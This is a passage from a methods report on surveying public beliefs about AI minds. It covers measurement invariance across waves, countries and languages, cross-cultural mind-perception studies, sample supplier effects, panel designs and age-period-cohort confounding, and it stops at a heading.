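Researchers can't test the invariance of a single yes/no question, such as the AIMS question on whether any current AI is sentient, because there is no other item to compare it with. *The awareness attribution scale* (2025) covers 14 aspects of awareness with one item each, so researchers can't test the invariance of any aspect separately either.

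With two items per factor, as on the AIMS sliders for thinking and feeling, a test can detect a problem but can't show which item caused it. If one item rises by 12 points and the other doesn't move, the first may have become easier to agree with, but it is equally possible that the attitude rose and the second item became harder to agree with. Partial invariance doesn't solve this, because it requires at least two unchanged items.

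For two items with equal loadings, the scalar test checks whether both averages changed by the same amount. Readers can try this with the two AIMS samples from 2023, where one sample rated "robots/AIs" and the other rated large language models. Robots/AIs scored 4.1 points higher for experiencing emotions and 4.6 points higher for having feelings, so the two gaps were nearly equal. For thinking analytically and being rational, the gaps were 9.4 and 5.8 points, a difference of 3.6.

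If the ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the two thinking sliders correlate at 0.7, that difference of 3.6 has a standard error of about 1. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 1.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The label seems to have affected the two thinking items differently. Perhaps people find it especially natural to call robots analytical or language models rational. Alternatively, if the loading for thinking analytically is about 1.6 times that for being rational, a single difference in attitude could produce both gaps. The raw data could show whether the loadings differ that much.

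With three items, researchers can see which one differs from the other two, but two items could change in meaning together over time. Four or more items give some protection against this, so a new tracker should include at least four for each score whose trend researchers want to interpret.

### What researchers have tested so far

Invariance testing has become much more common in comparative research, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which very few social science studies had tested for invariance before comparing groups. Few invariance tests of mind attribution have been published, and none appears to compare ratings of AI across survey years or birth cohorts.

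The closest relevant tests compare groups other than waves or cohorts. Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, gave 492 UK adults a 20-item questionnaire about seeing human qualities in things such as computers, the weather and childhood toys. They compared the 62 who had many autistic traits with the 430 who had fewer. The questionnaire failed at the configural step, which is unsurprising because its two-factor model, with one factor for adulthood and one for childhood, already fitted the whole sample poorly (CFI 0.80).

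After Clutterbuck and colleagues cut the questionnaire from 20 items to nine, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by less than 0.01 at the metric, scalar and strict steps. The high-trait group had significantly higher overall anthropomorphism scores on the 20-item version, after adjustment for age and sex (p = 0.021), but not on the nine-item version (p = 0.088). A link between autistic traits and anthropomorphism remained when the researchers used the full range of trait scores instead of two groups. The invariance result is encouraging but needs to be tested in a new sample, because the researchers selected the nine items using the same people's answers. The groups were also very unequal in size, which made the test easier to pass.

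Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, compared 150 women and 121 men in Italy. They tested only the configural step, and the CFI was 0.87, below their own recommended minimum of 0.90. They still concluded that women and men interpret the items in the same way and that the loadings are stable, although those conclusions require at least a metric test. For this comparison, participants rated human silhouettes. Miraglia and colleagues then used the questionnaire to compare humans with a dog and a robot, but an item such as "understand" may relate differently to the other items when people rate a robot.

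The same question arises when studies compare people by age or level of AI use. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that the tendency to see AI as humanlike first rises with age and then declines, but does not differ significantly between light and heavy users. Both conclusions depend on scalar invariance. For example, if heavy users' true average were 5 points higher but their intercepts were 5 points lower, the two groups would appear to be the same.

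*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) reports that both users and non-users who perceived companion chatbots as more conscious had more positive opinions of them. To compare the strength of this link between the two groups, researchers would need metric invariance. David and colleagues (2025) developed an anthropomorphism measure for both adults and young children, partly to let researchers compare age groups and follow people over time. Shared questions make such comparisons possible, but children and adults may still understand the questions differently.

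The HRI Scale Database, run at George Mason University, shows how thoroughly the common scales have been checked. Its developers' paper, *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026), describes 53 scales that trained raters judged on 13 criteria, such as a clear definition and a large enough sample. None of the criteria requires an invariance test, so a scale can score 100% even if nobody has checked whether it works the same way across ages or years.

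The table shows three of the criteria for Gray and colleagues' 18 capacities, Malle's 20-item scale and the scale in the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* entry. A further test of structure rechecks the factors after the first analysis. Reliability is how consistently the items measure the same thing, and validity is whether scores relate to other measures as they should.

| Scale | Overall rating | Further test of structure | Reliability reported | Validity tested |
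|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 69% | No | No | Yes |
| Malle's scale | 85% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unidimensional scale | 62% | Yes | No | Yes |

No scale in the table passes all three checks, and some of the passes are weak. The raters note that Gray and colleagues did not compare their scale with a previously validated measure. For the unidimensional scale, the raters counted a consistent pattern across several entities as a test of validity. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) entry also rates that general measure of anthropomorphism at 69%.

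These scales have at least had some formal development. Saad and colleagues cite an analysis of 889 conference papers on human–robot interaction that used scales, which found that 92% of the papers relied on questions researchers had written or adapted without validating them.

### The test that the AIMS data would allow

Pauketat and colleagues have published the 2021 and 2023 AIMS data, along with the code for cleaning and weighting them, so anyone can run the missing test on these two waves. The test would start with the four sliders and two factors, thinking and feeling. The configural step has only one degree of freedom per wave, so it can detect few problems. Constraining the loadings to be equal across waves adds two degrees of freedom in total, and constraining the intercepts adds another two. With about 1,200 people per wave and the same assumptions as before (a standard deviation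 of 30 and a correlation of 0.7), the intercept test would usually detect a 3-point shift in one slider relative to the other slider on the same factor.

The four AIMS anthropomorphism items, which ask about robots, computers, AI and digital simulations, would allow a more informative test. They form a single score, so an analyst could check whether one item changes differently from the other three. The item about the intentions of "the average AI" is a likely candidate, because chatbots may have changed what people picture as AI more than what they picture as a computer.

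The same data could also show whether people of different ages interpret the questions alike. Instead of dividing respondents into arbitrary age groups, the analyst can add age to the measurement equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + direct effect × age + error

If age has no direct effect on the answer, people with the same attitude give the same expected answer at any age. If the direct effect is −0.2 points per year, a 70-year-old will answer 8 points lower on average than a 30-year-old with the same attitude, so simple comparisons of ratings across ages can exaggerate or hide real differences in attitude. This method works with smaller samples than a comparison of separate groups, but its standard version assumes that the loadings are the same at every age. The analyst can check this by letting the loadings vary with age too.

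## Comparing countries and languages

The tests for comparing waves also apply to countries, but more can differ between countries. Translators have to find words for each capacity, people in some countries may choose extreme answers more often, and people in different countries may know different AI products. People may also divide the mind differently, so that items that form one score in the United States form two elsewhere.

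### Five countries and the place of emotions

Kara Weisman, whose US studies produced the body, heart and mind dimensions, later worked with a team of anthropologists and psychologists in the USA, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12. They asked about things including a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to UMass Amherst, one team member's university. The researchers approached adults in public places such as bus stations and asked for five minutes of their time, according to the journalist Sarah Sloat's article *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*. The questions covered 23 capacities and were deliberately simple, such as whether chickens ever feel sad. The team then analysed which answers varied together in each country.

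In all five countries, among both adults and children, cognitive abilities such as remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger. For example, some people thought a chicken could feel pain but not remember, while others thought something could remember without having bodily sensations.

According to Sloat, adults in the USA, Thailand and China treated social and emotional abilities as a third group, the "heart" dimension, but adults in Ghana and Vanuatu had no clear equivalent. Adults in Ghana grouped love and pride with the mind, while those in Vanuatu grouped pride with bodily sensations and happiness with cognition. Children resembled the adults around them most in separating mind from body and least in how they understood emotions.

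This is a serious problem for a cross-national experience score, because most such scores combine bodily sensations with emotions. Suppose a score averages hunger, pain, happiness and love, and every item has a loading of 12. In country A, emotions form their own dimension. In country B, as in Ghana, they rise and fall with thinking. If people in both countries become one unit more impressed by how well AI thinks, the experience score doesn't change in country A. In country B, the happiness and love ratings each rise by 12 points, so the score rises by 24 / 4 = 6. The AIMS feeling score would rise by 12 there, because both of its sliders concern emotions.

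The higher ratings in country B would be sincere, but the "experience" score there would partly reflect opinions about intelligence. The same problem arises within a single question when Ladak and colleagues ask about "physical or emotional" pain. A respondent who sees physical pain as bodily and emotional pain as mental has to give one rating for both.

Keeping only the items about bodily sensations would make scores easier to compare across countries but much less useful. Few people anywhere are likely to say that a chatbot gets hungry, so average scores would stay near zero whatever people thought about its emotions. It would be better to score bodily sensations, emotions and cognition separately, and to check in each country whether the emotion items form a single scale.

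In *What the mind is*, a commentary on the five-country study, Malle (2021) argues that the choice of capacities may have caused part of the difference. The 23 items left out morality and understanding other people's thoughts. In earlier US studies that included such items, the items formed a strong dimension of their own, and emotions moved towards experience. Without such items for contrast, Malle suggests, emotion and cognition may have looked similar enough to merge in Ghana and Vanuatu. The five-country data can't confirm this because they lack those items, but a study in Fiji, another Pacific country, included them.

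### People and gods in Fiji

Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked people to rate "most people" and God on simplified versions of Gray's 18 capacities. Their participants were 186 US adults, 202 Canadian students, 214 Fijians of Indian descent and 77 indigenous iTaukei Fijians. Using parallel analysis, they found the familiar two dimensions in ratings of human minds in North America, but three in Fiji.

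In the Fijian answers, agency split into two parts. One covered telling right from wrong, being aware and understanding other people's feelings, and the other covered planning and thinking. Among the US adults, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.73, so a single agency score would lose little information. The correlation was 0.34 among Indo-Fijians and only 0.06 among the iTaukei, for whom a single score would average two nearly unrelated scores.

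In the Fijian data, anger, fear, pride and embarrassment stayed in the experience dimension with pain and hunger. This fits Malle's suggestion that moral and social items separate emotions from cognition. But the comparison is imperfect, because the five-country study included Vanuatu rather than Fiji and covered many kinds of entity, while the Fijian participants rated people.

Pleasure, joy and self-control had such weak loadings in Fiji that Willard and McNamara left them out of the dimensions. Two of the four items that Ladak and colleagues used in the United States are about self-control and pleasure, so even an accurate translation of that short scale could fail in Fiji.

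North Americans' ratings of God still had two dimensions, but in Fiji agency was now a single dimension and experience split in two, with pride and embarrassment in one part and hunger, fear and the desire for possessions in the other. The same Fijian communities thus divided the mind differently depending on whose mind they were judging. Researchers who want to score AI in a new country therefore need ratings of AI from that country, since a structure found for people may not apply to AI.

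The Fijian structure calls for some caution. Its three dimensions explained 28% of the variation in answers, while the two North American dimensions explained 41%. Willard and McNamara say that unfamiliarity with questionnaires and rating scales may have added noise. The iTaukei sample was also too small to analyze separately, although leaving it out did not change the result. The interview format probably mattered less. Research assistants read the questions aloud in Fijian homes, and people answered by pointing to a visual scale. The 47 Canadian students who were interviewed in a similar way gave much the same average ratings as the other Canadian students.

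### Robots in Japan

In two Japanese studies, researchers asked people directly about machines. For *Psychological Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Kamide, Eyssel and Arai (2013) translated Gray's 18 capacities into Japanese and had the result translated back into English as a check. They showed each of 1,200 people a photograph of one of six robots or one of two humans. Agency formed one dimension, as in Gray's study, but experience split into two. The strongest items were fear and pain in the first, and consciousness, personality, pride and desire in the second.

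Kamide and colleagues call the halves negative and positive experience. They suggest that people in a collectivist society pay special attention to whether a newcomer is socially acceptable. The labels are questionable because consciousness, which had the highest loading on the "positive" half, is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The split is also weak evidence of a cultural difference, because the study had no Western sample for comparison and Malle's US participants also separated positive from negative feelings when they said what they would want in a robot. Still, the split means that a Japanese experience score based on pain and fear could move differently from one based on consciousness and desire.

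In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75 to rate an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. They found two dimensions, which they named experience and agency (eigenvalues of 11.4 and 2.2). Robots and supercomputers scored above adult humans on agency, which they had not done in Gray's survey. The researchers suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do.

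The scoring method may explain this result. All 18 capacities load between 0.62 and 0.89 on the first dimension, which looks like the general "more mind" dimension that Gray's data had before rotation. The second dimension contrasts planning, which loads at 0.585, with hunger, which loads at −0.567. If the two ratings are weighted by these loadings, an adult rated one standard deviation above average on both scores 0.585 − 0.567, or about 0.02. A supercomputer rated half a standard deviation above average on planning and one below on hunger scores 0.29 + 0.57 = 0.86. The computer scores far higher on "agency" even though it is rated lower on planning, because its low hunger rating raises its score. Comparing the plain averages for planning, memory and thought would show whether Japanese respondents really rated machines above people.

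Takahashi and colleagues also question whether researchers should ask about capacities at all. Some Japanese people hold memorial ceremonies for their dolls or scissors because they believe that objects develop minds after long use. A person who is asked whether a robot can feel hunger may answer from what they know about machines, even if they have a strong impression that the robot has a mind. The researchers therefore also collected ratings from 1 to 7 on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm. The two main dimensions of these ratings correlated at 0.80 with experience and 0.75 with agency.

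The adjectives are recommended for use in any culture but were tested only in Japan. They may also measure how much people like robots as much as whether people think robots have minds. The items that loaded most strongly on the "emotion" dimension were "nice", "positive" and "kind". In a country where people are fond of robots, respondents could rate them highly on all three without believing that robots feel anything.

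### One chatbot in ten countries

When people in different countries answer questions about "AI", they may be thinking of different products. The experiments in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* avoid this problem by giving everyone the same chatbot. In late summer 2024, researchers at Google had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Participants chatted and answered questions in the national survey language, such as Hindi in India and Arabic in Egypt.

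Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten attributes, including humanlike, intelligent, conscious and moral. The researchers decided in advance not to combine the ten into one score, because they expected the attributes to behave differently. This was sensible, given how emotions moved between dimensions in Ghana, Vanuatu and Fiji. But nobody can test the invariance of an attribute measured with one item.

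On the humanlike item, the countries fell into two groups. Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, while the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29. Japan and South Korea were in the lower group, so the split is not simply between East and West. Ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States (correlation of 0.52), but with ten countries this could easily be chance (p = 0.127).

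The researchers formed the two groups after seeing the averages, which guarantees some gap between them. With about 100 people per country and a standard deviation of about 1.2, each national average has a standard error of 0.12. If all ten countries had the same true average, sorting them into a top six and a bottom four would produce a gap of about 0.2. The actual gap was 0.69, so answers really did differ between countries. Comparisons between two countries are much less certain, since a difference has to be about a third of a point before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

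In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six of the countries were assigned to versions of the chatbot that differed in how humanlike they were. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and showed warmth. It raised the humanlike rating by 0.39 points overall. The effect was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

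That pattern is weaker evidence of a cultural difference than it may appear. Each country had about 100 people per version, which gives roughly a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39. Even if the design had that effect in every country, the result would not be statistically significant in three or more of the six countries about four times in ten. The researchers describe the national results as exploratory.

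Participants' experiences also differed, even though they all used the same chatbot. GPT-4o may write more naturally in some languages than in others, and people chose what to talk about. China is missing because people there could not access the model at the time. A worldwide survey that asked about ChatGPT by name would have the same gap, and one that asked about "chatbots" would collect opinions of whichever products people in each country use. Differences between countries could then reflect the products, so it helps to ask all respondents which system they had in mind.

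### Adapting one scale into Italian

Translators can remove some problems before anyone takes the survey. In the 2026 Italian validation study of *The awareness attribution scale*, researchers from Sheffield and Genoa started with a machine translation of the 14 items. Two native Italian speakers reviewed it separately, and one of them did not know what the scale was for. A bilingual translator who had never seen the English original then translated the Italian back into English, and the team compared this new English version with the original item by item.

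The comparison exposed an ambiguity in the item "can understand why it has its own identity". The Italian word *perché* means both "why" and "because", and the back-translation came out as "can understand because it has its own identity". The team replaced the word with a phrase meaning "for what reason". Experts then discussed every item again.

In a test with 200 Italians, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were 1.16 for a rock, 2.68 for a humanoid robot, 3.77 for a dog and 4.90 for a human. This order matched the English study. The items also gave consistent results, with a reliability coefficient of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1 for the robot.

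The researchers describe this as evidence of measurement invariance across languages and cultures, but they report no test that compares the two language versions. Reliability within Italy can't replace such a test. If the translation raised every Italian answer by one point, the answers would still rise and fall together and the coefficient would stay at 0.89, but the robot's average would be one point too high.

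### Words that do not match

Back-translation reveals a word's second meaning only if the translator picks the wrong one. Italian *coscienza* can mean consciousness or conscience, and a translator would probably translate it back as "consciousness". Italian respondents might still have morality partly in mind when they rated a robot's *coscienza*. The awareness scale avoids this problem because its items describe abilities, such as thinking about an idea, and never use the word.

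Some languages differ far more from English. In *Mind*, an encyclopedia article on the anthropology of mind, Luhrmann (2021) describes the Chewong of Malaysia, who have very few words for inner states although they do have emotions. Akan speakers in Ghana see planning as the mind's central function, and they describe as bodily much of what English speakers would call mental. Answers to a survey item about planning may therefore reflect views of "mind" in general more closely there than in the United States.

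Religious words need the same care. The Animism Scale for Adults has an item about accepting that a sea god lives in the sea. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* replaced "God" with "Spirit" because some traditions have many gods or none. The new word probably suits more people, but scores from the changed item can't be compared directly with scores from the original. An item on whether AI has a soul would raise similar questions in any survey that covers several religions.

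Some distinctions do appear across countries. In *“Think” and “believe” across cultures*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann found a shared distinction between thinking and believing in the same five countries as the study of body and mind. In a six-country study of how people expect children's minds to develop, respondents agreed that perception comes before reflection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*. One of the study's researchers warned that six countries cannot show that a view is universal.

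"Conscious" may be one of the less reliable words even when translated well. In the ten-country study, 75% of participants rated GPT-4o as conscious. When asked in open questions what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation. Perhaps many participants used "conscious" to mean attentive or responsive. Before the main survey, interviewers could check this by asking a few dozen people in each country to explain their rating in their own words.

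In some places, people consider it rude or impossible to say what someone else is thinking. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind and have reported it from many Pacific societies. Willard and McNamara expected it to push iTaukei Fijians towards neutral answers, but the iTaukei clearly distinguished between the capacities of people, God and ancestral spirits. Reluctance to discuss minds in conversation may not prevent people from rating them in a survey.

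### Extreme answers and moderate ones

Two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers because one avoids the ends of the scale. If that habit is common in a country, it affects the national average. Suppose people in one country prefer moderate answers and, on a scale from 1 to 5, give AI an average of 4.0 for thinking and 2.0 for feeling. People in a second country hold the same beliefs but place every answer 30% further from the midpoint of 3, so their averages are 4.3 and 1.7. They would wrongly appear more impressed by AI's thinking and more sceptical about its feelings.

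The published figures allow a rough check for extreme answering in the ten-country study. To raise an average of 3.29 to 3.98 through more extreme answers alone, people would have to place their answers more than three times as far from the midpoint of 3. That would also spread the answers out, but the standard deviation was slightly smaller in the countries with higher ratings (1.19 against 1.25). A tendency to give extreme answers is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. A habit of giving generous ratings is harder to rule out, because it would raise most answers by a similar amount and barely change the spread. The paper reports no check for either habit.

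Willard and McNamara had a related problem in Fiji, where people tend to give God the highest possible rating on many questions. They therefore asked how good God is at remembering things "compared to most people". The same wording might help with AI, since respondents could otherwise give a chatbot the maximum for memory, and later surveys couldn't record an increase. But the answers would also depend on what respondents think of people. North Americans rated people much higher on experience than either Fijian group did, so "more than most people" may refer to different levels in the two places.

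Comparison entities have the same problem. A rock and an adult human are good fixed points for tracking one country over time, but the Fijian ratings suggest that ratings of the adult may vary between countries. Ratings of the rock may vary too, since Luhrmann cites work on animist societies, for instance in Amazonia, where people hold that even rocks have minds. Anchoring vignettes, which describe fictional cases, avoid beliefs about real entities but still have to keep their meaning in translation.

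### Which comparisons the evidence allows

Correlations within a country are the safest to study. If the scale is valid in each country, researchers can test whether people in Brazil who attribute more feeling to chatbots also trust them more, then test the same in Japan. A positive link in both countries is a sound finding even when the two translations have different intercepts.

Showing that the link is stronger in one country than in another also requires equal loadings. Willard and McNamara found that ratings of experience predicted expectations of punishment more strongly among Indo-Fijians than among North Americans. To compare the groups, they had to score everyone on the two North American dimensions, because the two parts of agency overlapped too much in North America to use separately. This scoring did not match the Fijians' answers, which could explain part of the difference.

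The next safest comparison is the direction of change in each country. A translation that makes an item easier to agree with raises the ratings in every wave, so it doesn't change whether they rise or fall over time. Suppose the rating for "having feelings" goes from 30 to 36 in one country and from 50 to 52 in another. If the meaning of the question stayed the same within each country, belief rose in both.

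If the item's loading is 12 in the first country and 4 in the second, rises of 6 and 2 both equal half a unit of attitude (6 / 12 and 2 / 4). The larger rise therefore does not show that belief rose three times as much in the first country. A popular new chatbot released in only one of the countries could also make the two trends differ, by changing what people there picture as AI.

The evidence does not yet support comparisons of levels, such as a ranking of countries by how conscious people think chatbots are. Such comparisons require equal loadings and equal intercepts, and neither the ten-country study nor the Italian one reports a test of them. The Google researchers have published their data, which include ratings on all ten attributes from 400 people in each of six countries. An analyst could use the data to find which attributes group together in each country, and then test whether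 any of these groups meet the requirements.

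## Choosing the sample and the schedule

Two samples of adults from the same country can answer many of the same survey questions differently. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and other survey panels, and to 1,510 from the research platform Prolific. They chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age and sex. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

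| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mind index (average of the four sliders) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Some current AI is sentient: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Some current AI is sentient: no | 45% | 64% |
| Some current AI is sentient: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

Members of the Prolific sample were more likely to think sentient AI was possible, but less likely to think it already existed. They were also more educated, more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI.

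These differences don't explain the gap in the mind index. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap would disappear if both samples had the same mix of traits, including age, sex, income, politics and exposure to AI. Their estimate was −44%, meaning that, based on these traits, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample (0.44 × 5.0). It actually scored 5.0 points lower, so adjusting the Prolific answers for these traits would widen the gap to about 7.2 points.

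Nobody knows which sample is closer to the truth, because there is no record of what the whole population believes about AI minds. The Ipsos sample is the safer choice for describing the public, since it matches the census on education and income as well as age and sex. But people who agree to take online surveys may differ from other people in ways that no quota covers.

A change of supplier can therefore look like a trend. In the 2024 wave of AIMS, 17% of the Ipsos sample said that some current AI was sentient, compared with 11% of the Prolific sample. The 2023 figure was 18.8%, so if the 2024 wave had used only Prolific, it would have appeared to show that belief had fallen by two-fifths.

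Changing how people take part carries the same risk. Germany's public health institute recently set up a panel whose members answer mostly online. According to *Health monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute*, early signs suggest that people in poor health are more likely to join the panel than to take part in telephone surveys. An AI survey that moved from telephone to web might similarly draw more chatbot users into its sample.

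If researchers have to change supplier, they can use both suppliers in one wave and subtract the gap between the two sets of results from later results. In the 2024 comparison, the gap in the mind index had a standard error of 0.9 points, which would add uncertainty to every comparison across the switch. The gap may also shrink as chatbots become familiar to everyone, so a correction from 2024 might be wrong by 2030.

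### New people or the same people

AIMS recruits new people for every wave, so it can't show who changed their mind. If 18% say yes to the sentience question in two successive waves, the same people in the population could hold that view both times, or half of them could have dropped it while an equal number of others adopted it. Distinguishing these cases requires a panel, which surveys the same people in each wave.

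However, a person's answer can change even if their belief hasn't. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, interviewed the same people in 2006 and 2008. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) examined questions whose true answers could not have changed between the interviews. One question asked how their family's income compared with other families' when they were growing up, and only 59.6% of people gave the same answer both times. If people are this inconsistent about their own past, many who move a slider from 30 to 45 between surveys may not have changed their view of AI.

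A third wave helps separate lasting change from noise. If people answer 30 and then 50 because their belief changed, their third answers should average about 50. If they have a settled view and both answers were temporary deviations from it, their third answers should average about 40, because the first two answers are equally good guides to that view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this logic to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the GSS panels of 2006 to 2014 and found that most of the change in individuals did not last.

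Beliefs about AI may be less settled than most of the attitudes in the GSS. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change somewhat more often among younger people and on high-profile issues, and AI is now one. A three-wave panel could show whether a rise in mind attribution after a new product is released lasts.

#### People who drop out

Panels lose members over time. In the GSS, 79.7% of those still eligible took part again after two years. At that rate, about 64% would remain after a second reinterview (0.797 × 0.797). Smith and Son compared 132 characteristics and found a consistent bias in 28 of them, averaging 1.6 percentage points. People under 50, renters and unmarried people were among those more likely to leave. People who often answered "don't know" were no more likely to leave than others, which is reassuring because so many people are unsure about AI minds.

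Dropout can still create a false trend. Suppose 80 of 100 people rate AI at 35 and stay in the panel, while the other 20 rate it at 45 and leave. The first wave averages 37 and the second 35, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the 80 people who answered twice removes the false decline, but the result describes only people who stay in panels.

A panel's members also age, so an adult panel recruited in 2021 contains nobody who turned 18 in 2024. IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* warns that panels have difficulty capturing population change and migration. This is a serious weakness when the youngest adults have had the most unusual exposure to AI.

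#### People who get used to the questions

Asking the same people repeatedly can also change their answers, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone asked to rate a chatbot's feelings may read about the subject afterwards and form an opinion they would not otherwise have had.

In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) tested for such effects in Pew Research Center's standing panel of more than 13,000 Americans. After a November 2019 survey about news, they invited 10,855 members to six more surveys on that subject and excluded another 1,000. In August 2020, 50% of the frequently questioned group said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of the excluded group. New recruits also reported discussing politics more than existing members did.

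Amaya and colleagues found no sign that the surveys had made people more politically engaged, apart from a slight rise in voter registration soon after people joined the panel. They think the lower figures are probably more honest, because people who trust the researchers exaggerate less. More honest answers would improve a single estimate, but measuring a trend requires answers that are equally honest in every wave. If panel members gradually become more candid, the results can fall by 7 points while their behaviour stays the same.

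Evidence from the GSS is less reassuring. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) compared people who joined the GSS in 2006 with people who joined in 2008 and concluded that conditioning could affect a wide range of attitudes and behaviours. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of bias in at least some items. In a separate online experiment, Halpern-Manners questioned people again after a month or a year, and conditioning tended to be stronger after a month.

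None of these studies tested ratings of AI. Amaya and colleagues expect little conditioning for entrenched beliefs, such as those about God, and more when a question introduces something unfamiliar. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 38% were unsure whether any AI is sentient, so answers about AI minds are probably more prone to conditioning. It would be sensible to wait about a year between interviews and to place the AI questions in a panel that also covers other subjects.

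#### Combining both designs

Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS used rotating panels. The survey ran every two years, and in a full round it interviewed a new sample for the first time, the previous sample for the second time, and the sample before that for the third and last time. The new samples kept the survey up to date with the population, and the repeat interviews showed how individuals changed.

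In a rotating panel, new and returning members answer in the same weeks, so no external event can explain a difference between them. The difference could still come from dropout, because returning members have already shown they are willing to come back. Analysts can deal with this by limiting both groups to people who complete two interviews, but they have to wait for another wave to find out which new members qualify.

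Checks for the effects of repeated participation are weaker without new samples. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* describes an Austrian voter survey whose longest-serving members could have taken part in 23 waves. Its researchers tested whether experienced members failed more attention checks, rushed, gave the same answer to every question in a grid, or chose more extreme answers. But people who stay for 23 waves may have been unusually careful from the beginning.

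| Design | Net change in the public | Change in individuals | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | Yes, if recruitment stays the same | No | Invariance tests between waves |
| Panel | Only among those who stay | Yes, best with three waves | Invariance tests, and members can explain why their answers changed |
| Rotating panel with new samples | Yes, from the new samples | Yes, until members leave | Both of these checks |

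Asking members to explain a changed answer is especially useful when the meaning of a word may have changed. A person whose rating for "being rational" rose from 40 to 70 might say that chatbots now give better advice, or that they used to think "rational" meant unemotional. Interviewers should ask for explanations only after the person has completed all the ratings, because reminding people of their old answers could influence the new ones.

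### Age, period and cohort

Suppose young adults who grew up with chatbots attribute more feeling to AI than older people do. This could be an age effect, meaning that they hold this view because they are young and may grow out of it. It could also be a cohort effect, in which their early experience gave them a view that they will keep for life. Events in particular years, such as the release of a popular chatbot, may also affect the views of people of all ages, which would be a period effect.

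More data can't fully separate the three, because each person's age and birth year determine the year in which they answer:

period = cohort + age

Someone born in 2006 who answers a survey at age 20 must answer it in 2026, so researchers can't compare people of the same age and birth year across survey years. The invented averages below for "having feelings" show the difficulty.

| Age | 2026 | 2036 |
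|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 46 |
| 40 | 38 | 42 |
| 50 | 34 | 38 |

One explanation is that nobody ever changes their mind, but each generation starts 4 points higher than the one born ten years earlier. People born in 2006 would then give 46 at age 20 and still give 46 at 30, as in the table. Another explanation is that people's ratings fall by 4 points for every ten years they age, while progress in AI raises everyone's rating by 4 points per decade, with no differences between generations. This would produce exactly the same table, including 46 both times for people born in 2006.

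If AI stopped changing in 2036, the average would keep rising under the first explanation, as younger generations replaced older ones, but would stop rising under the second.

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, state the problem in general form. Suppose the answer depends on age, year and birth year in straight lines:

answer = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year

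Adding any number *v* to *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, changes the answer by *v* × (age + birth year − year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of effects therefore fit the data equally well. A panel doesn't solve this, because following people born in 2006 shows only that the effects of their ageing and of the decade's events add up to no change. A single survey can only compare age groups, which mixes age and cohort effects. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* adds that the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

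The problem concerns only the straight-line part of each effect, so researchers can still detect sudden jumps and bends. If people born after 2005 gave much higher ratings in 2026 than the trend among older people would predict, the jump would appear at about age 20. If it had moved to about age 30 by 2036, it would point to a cohort effect, but if it still appeared at about age 20, it would point to something about being young. The AIMS series began only in 2021, so it has had little time to reveal such a pattern.

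Assumptions can narrow the remaining possibilities. In the example, suppose growing older never makes people attribute more feeling to AI, and later generations never start lower than earlier ones. The age effect must then lie between −4 and 0 points per decade, and the cohort and period effects between 0 and +4. Fosse and Winship recommend this approach, called bounding, because readers can see the assumptions and reject any they find implausible.

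Asking people when they started using a chatbot regularly also helps, because it measures the supposed cause directly and lets researchers compare people of the same age who started at different times. However, the year of first use creates the same kind of equation, since years of experience equal the current year minus the year of first use. People who started early may also have been more interested in AI to begin with.

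### How many people to ask

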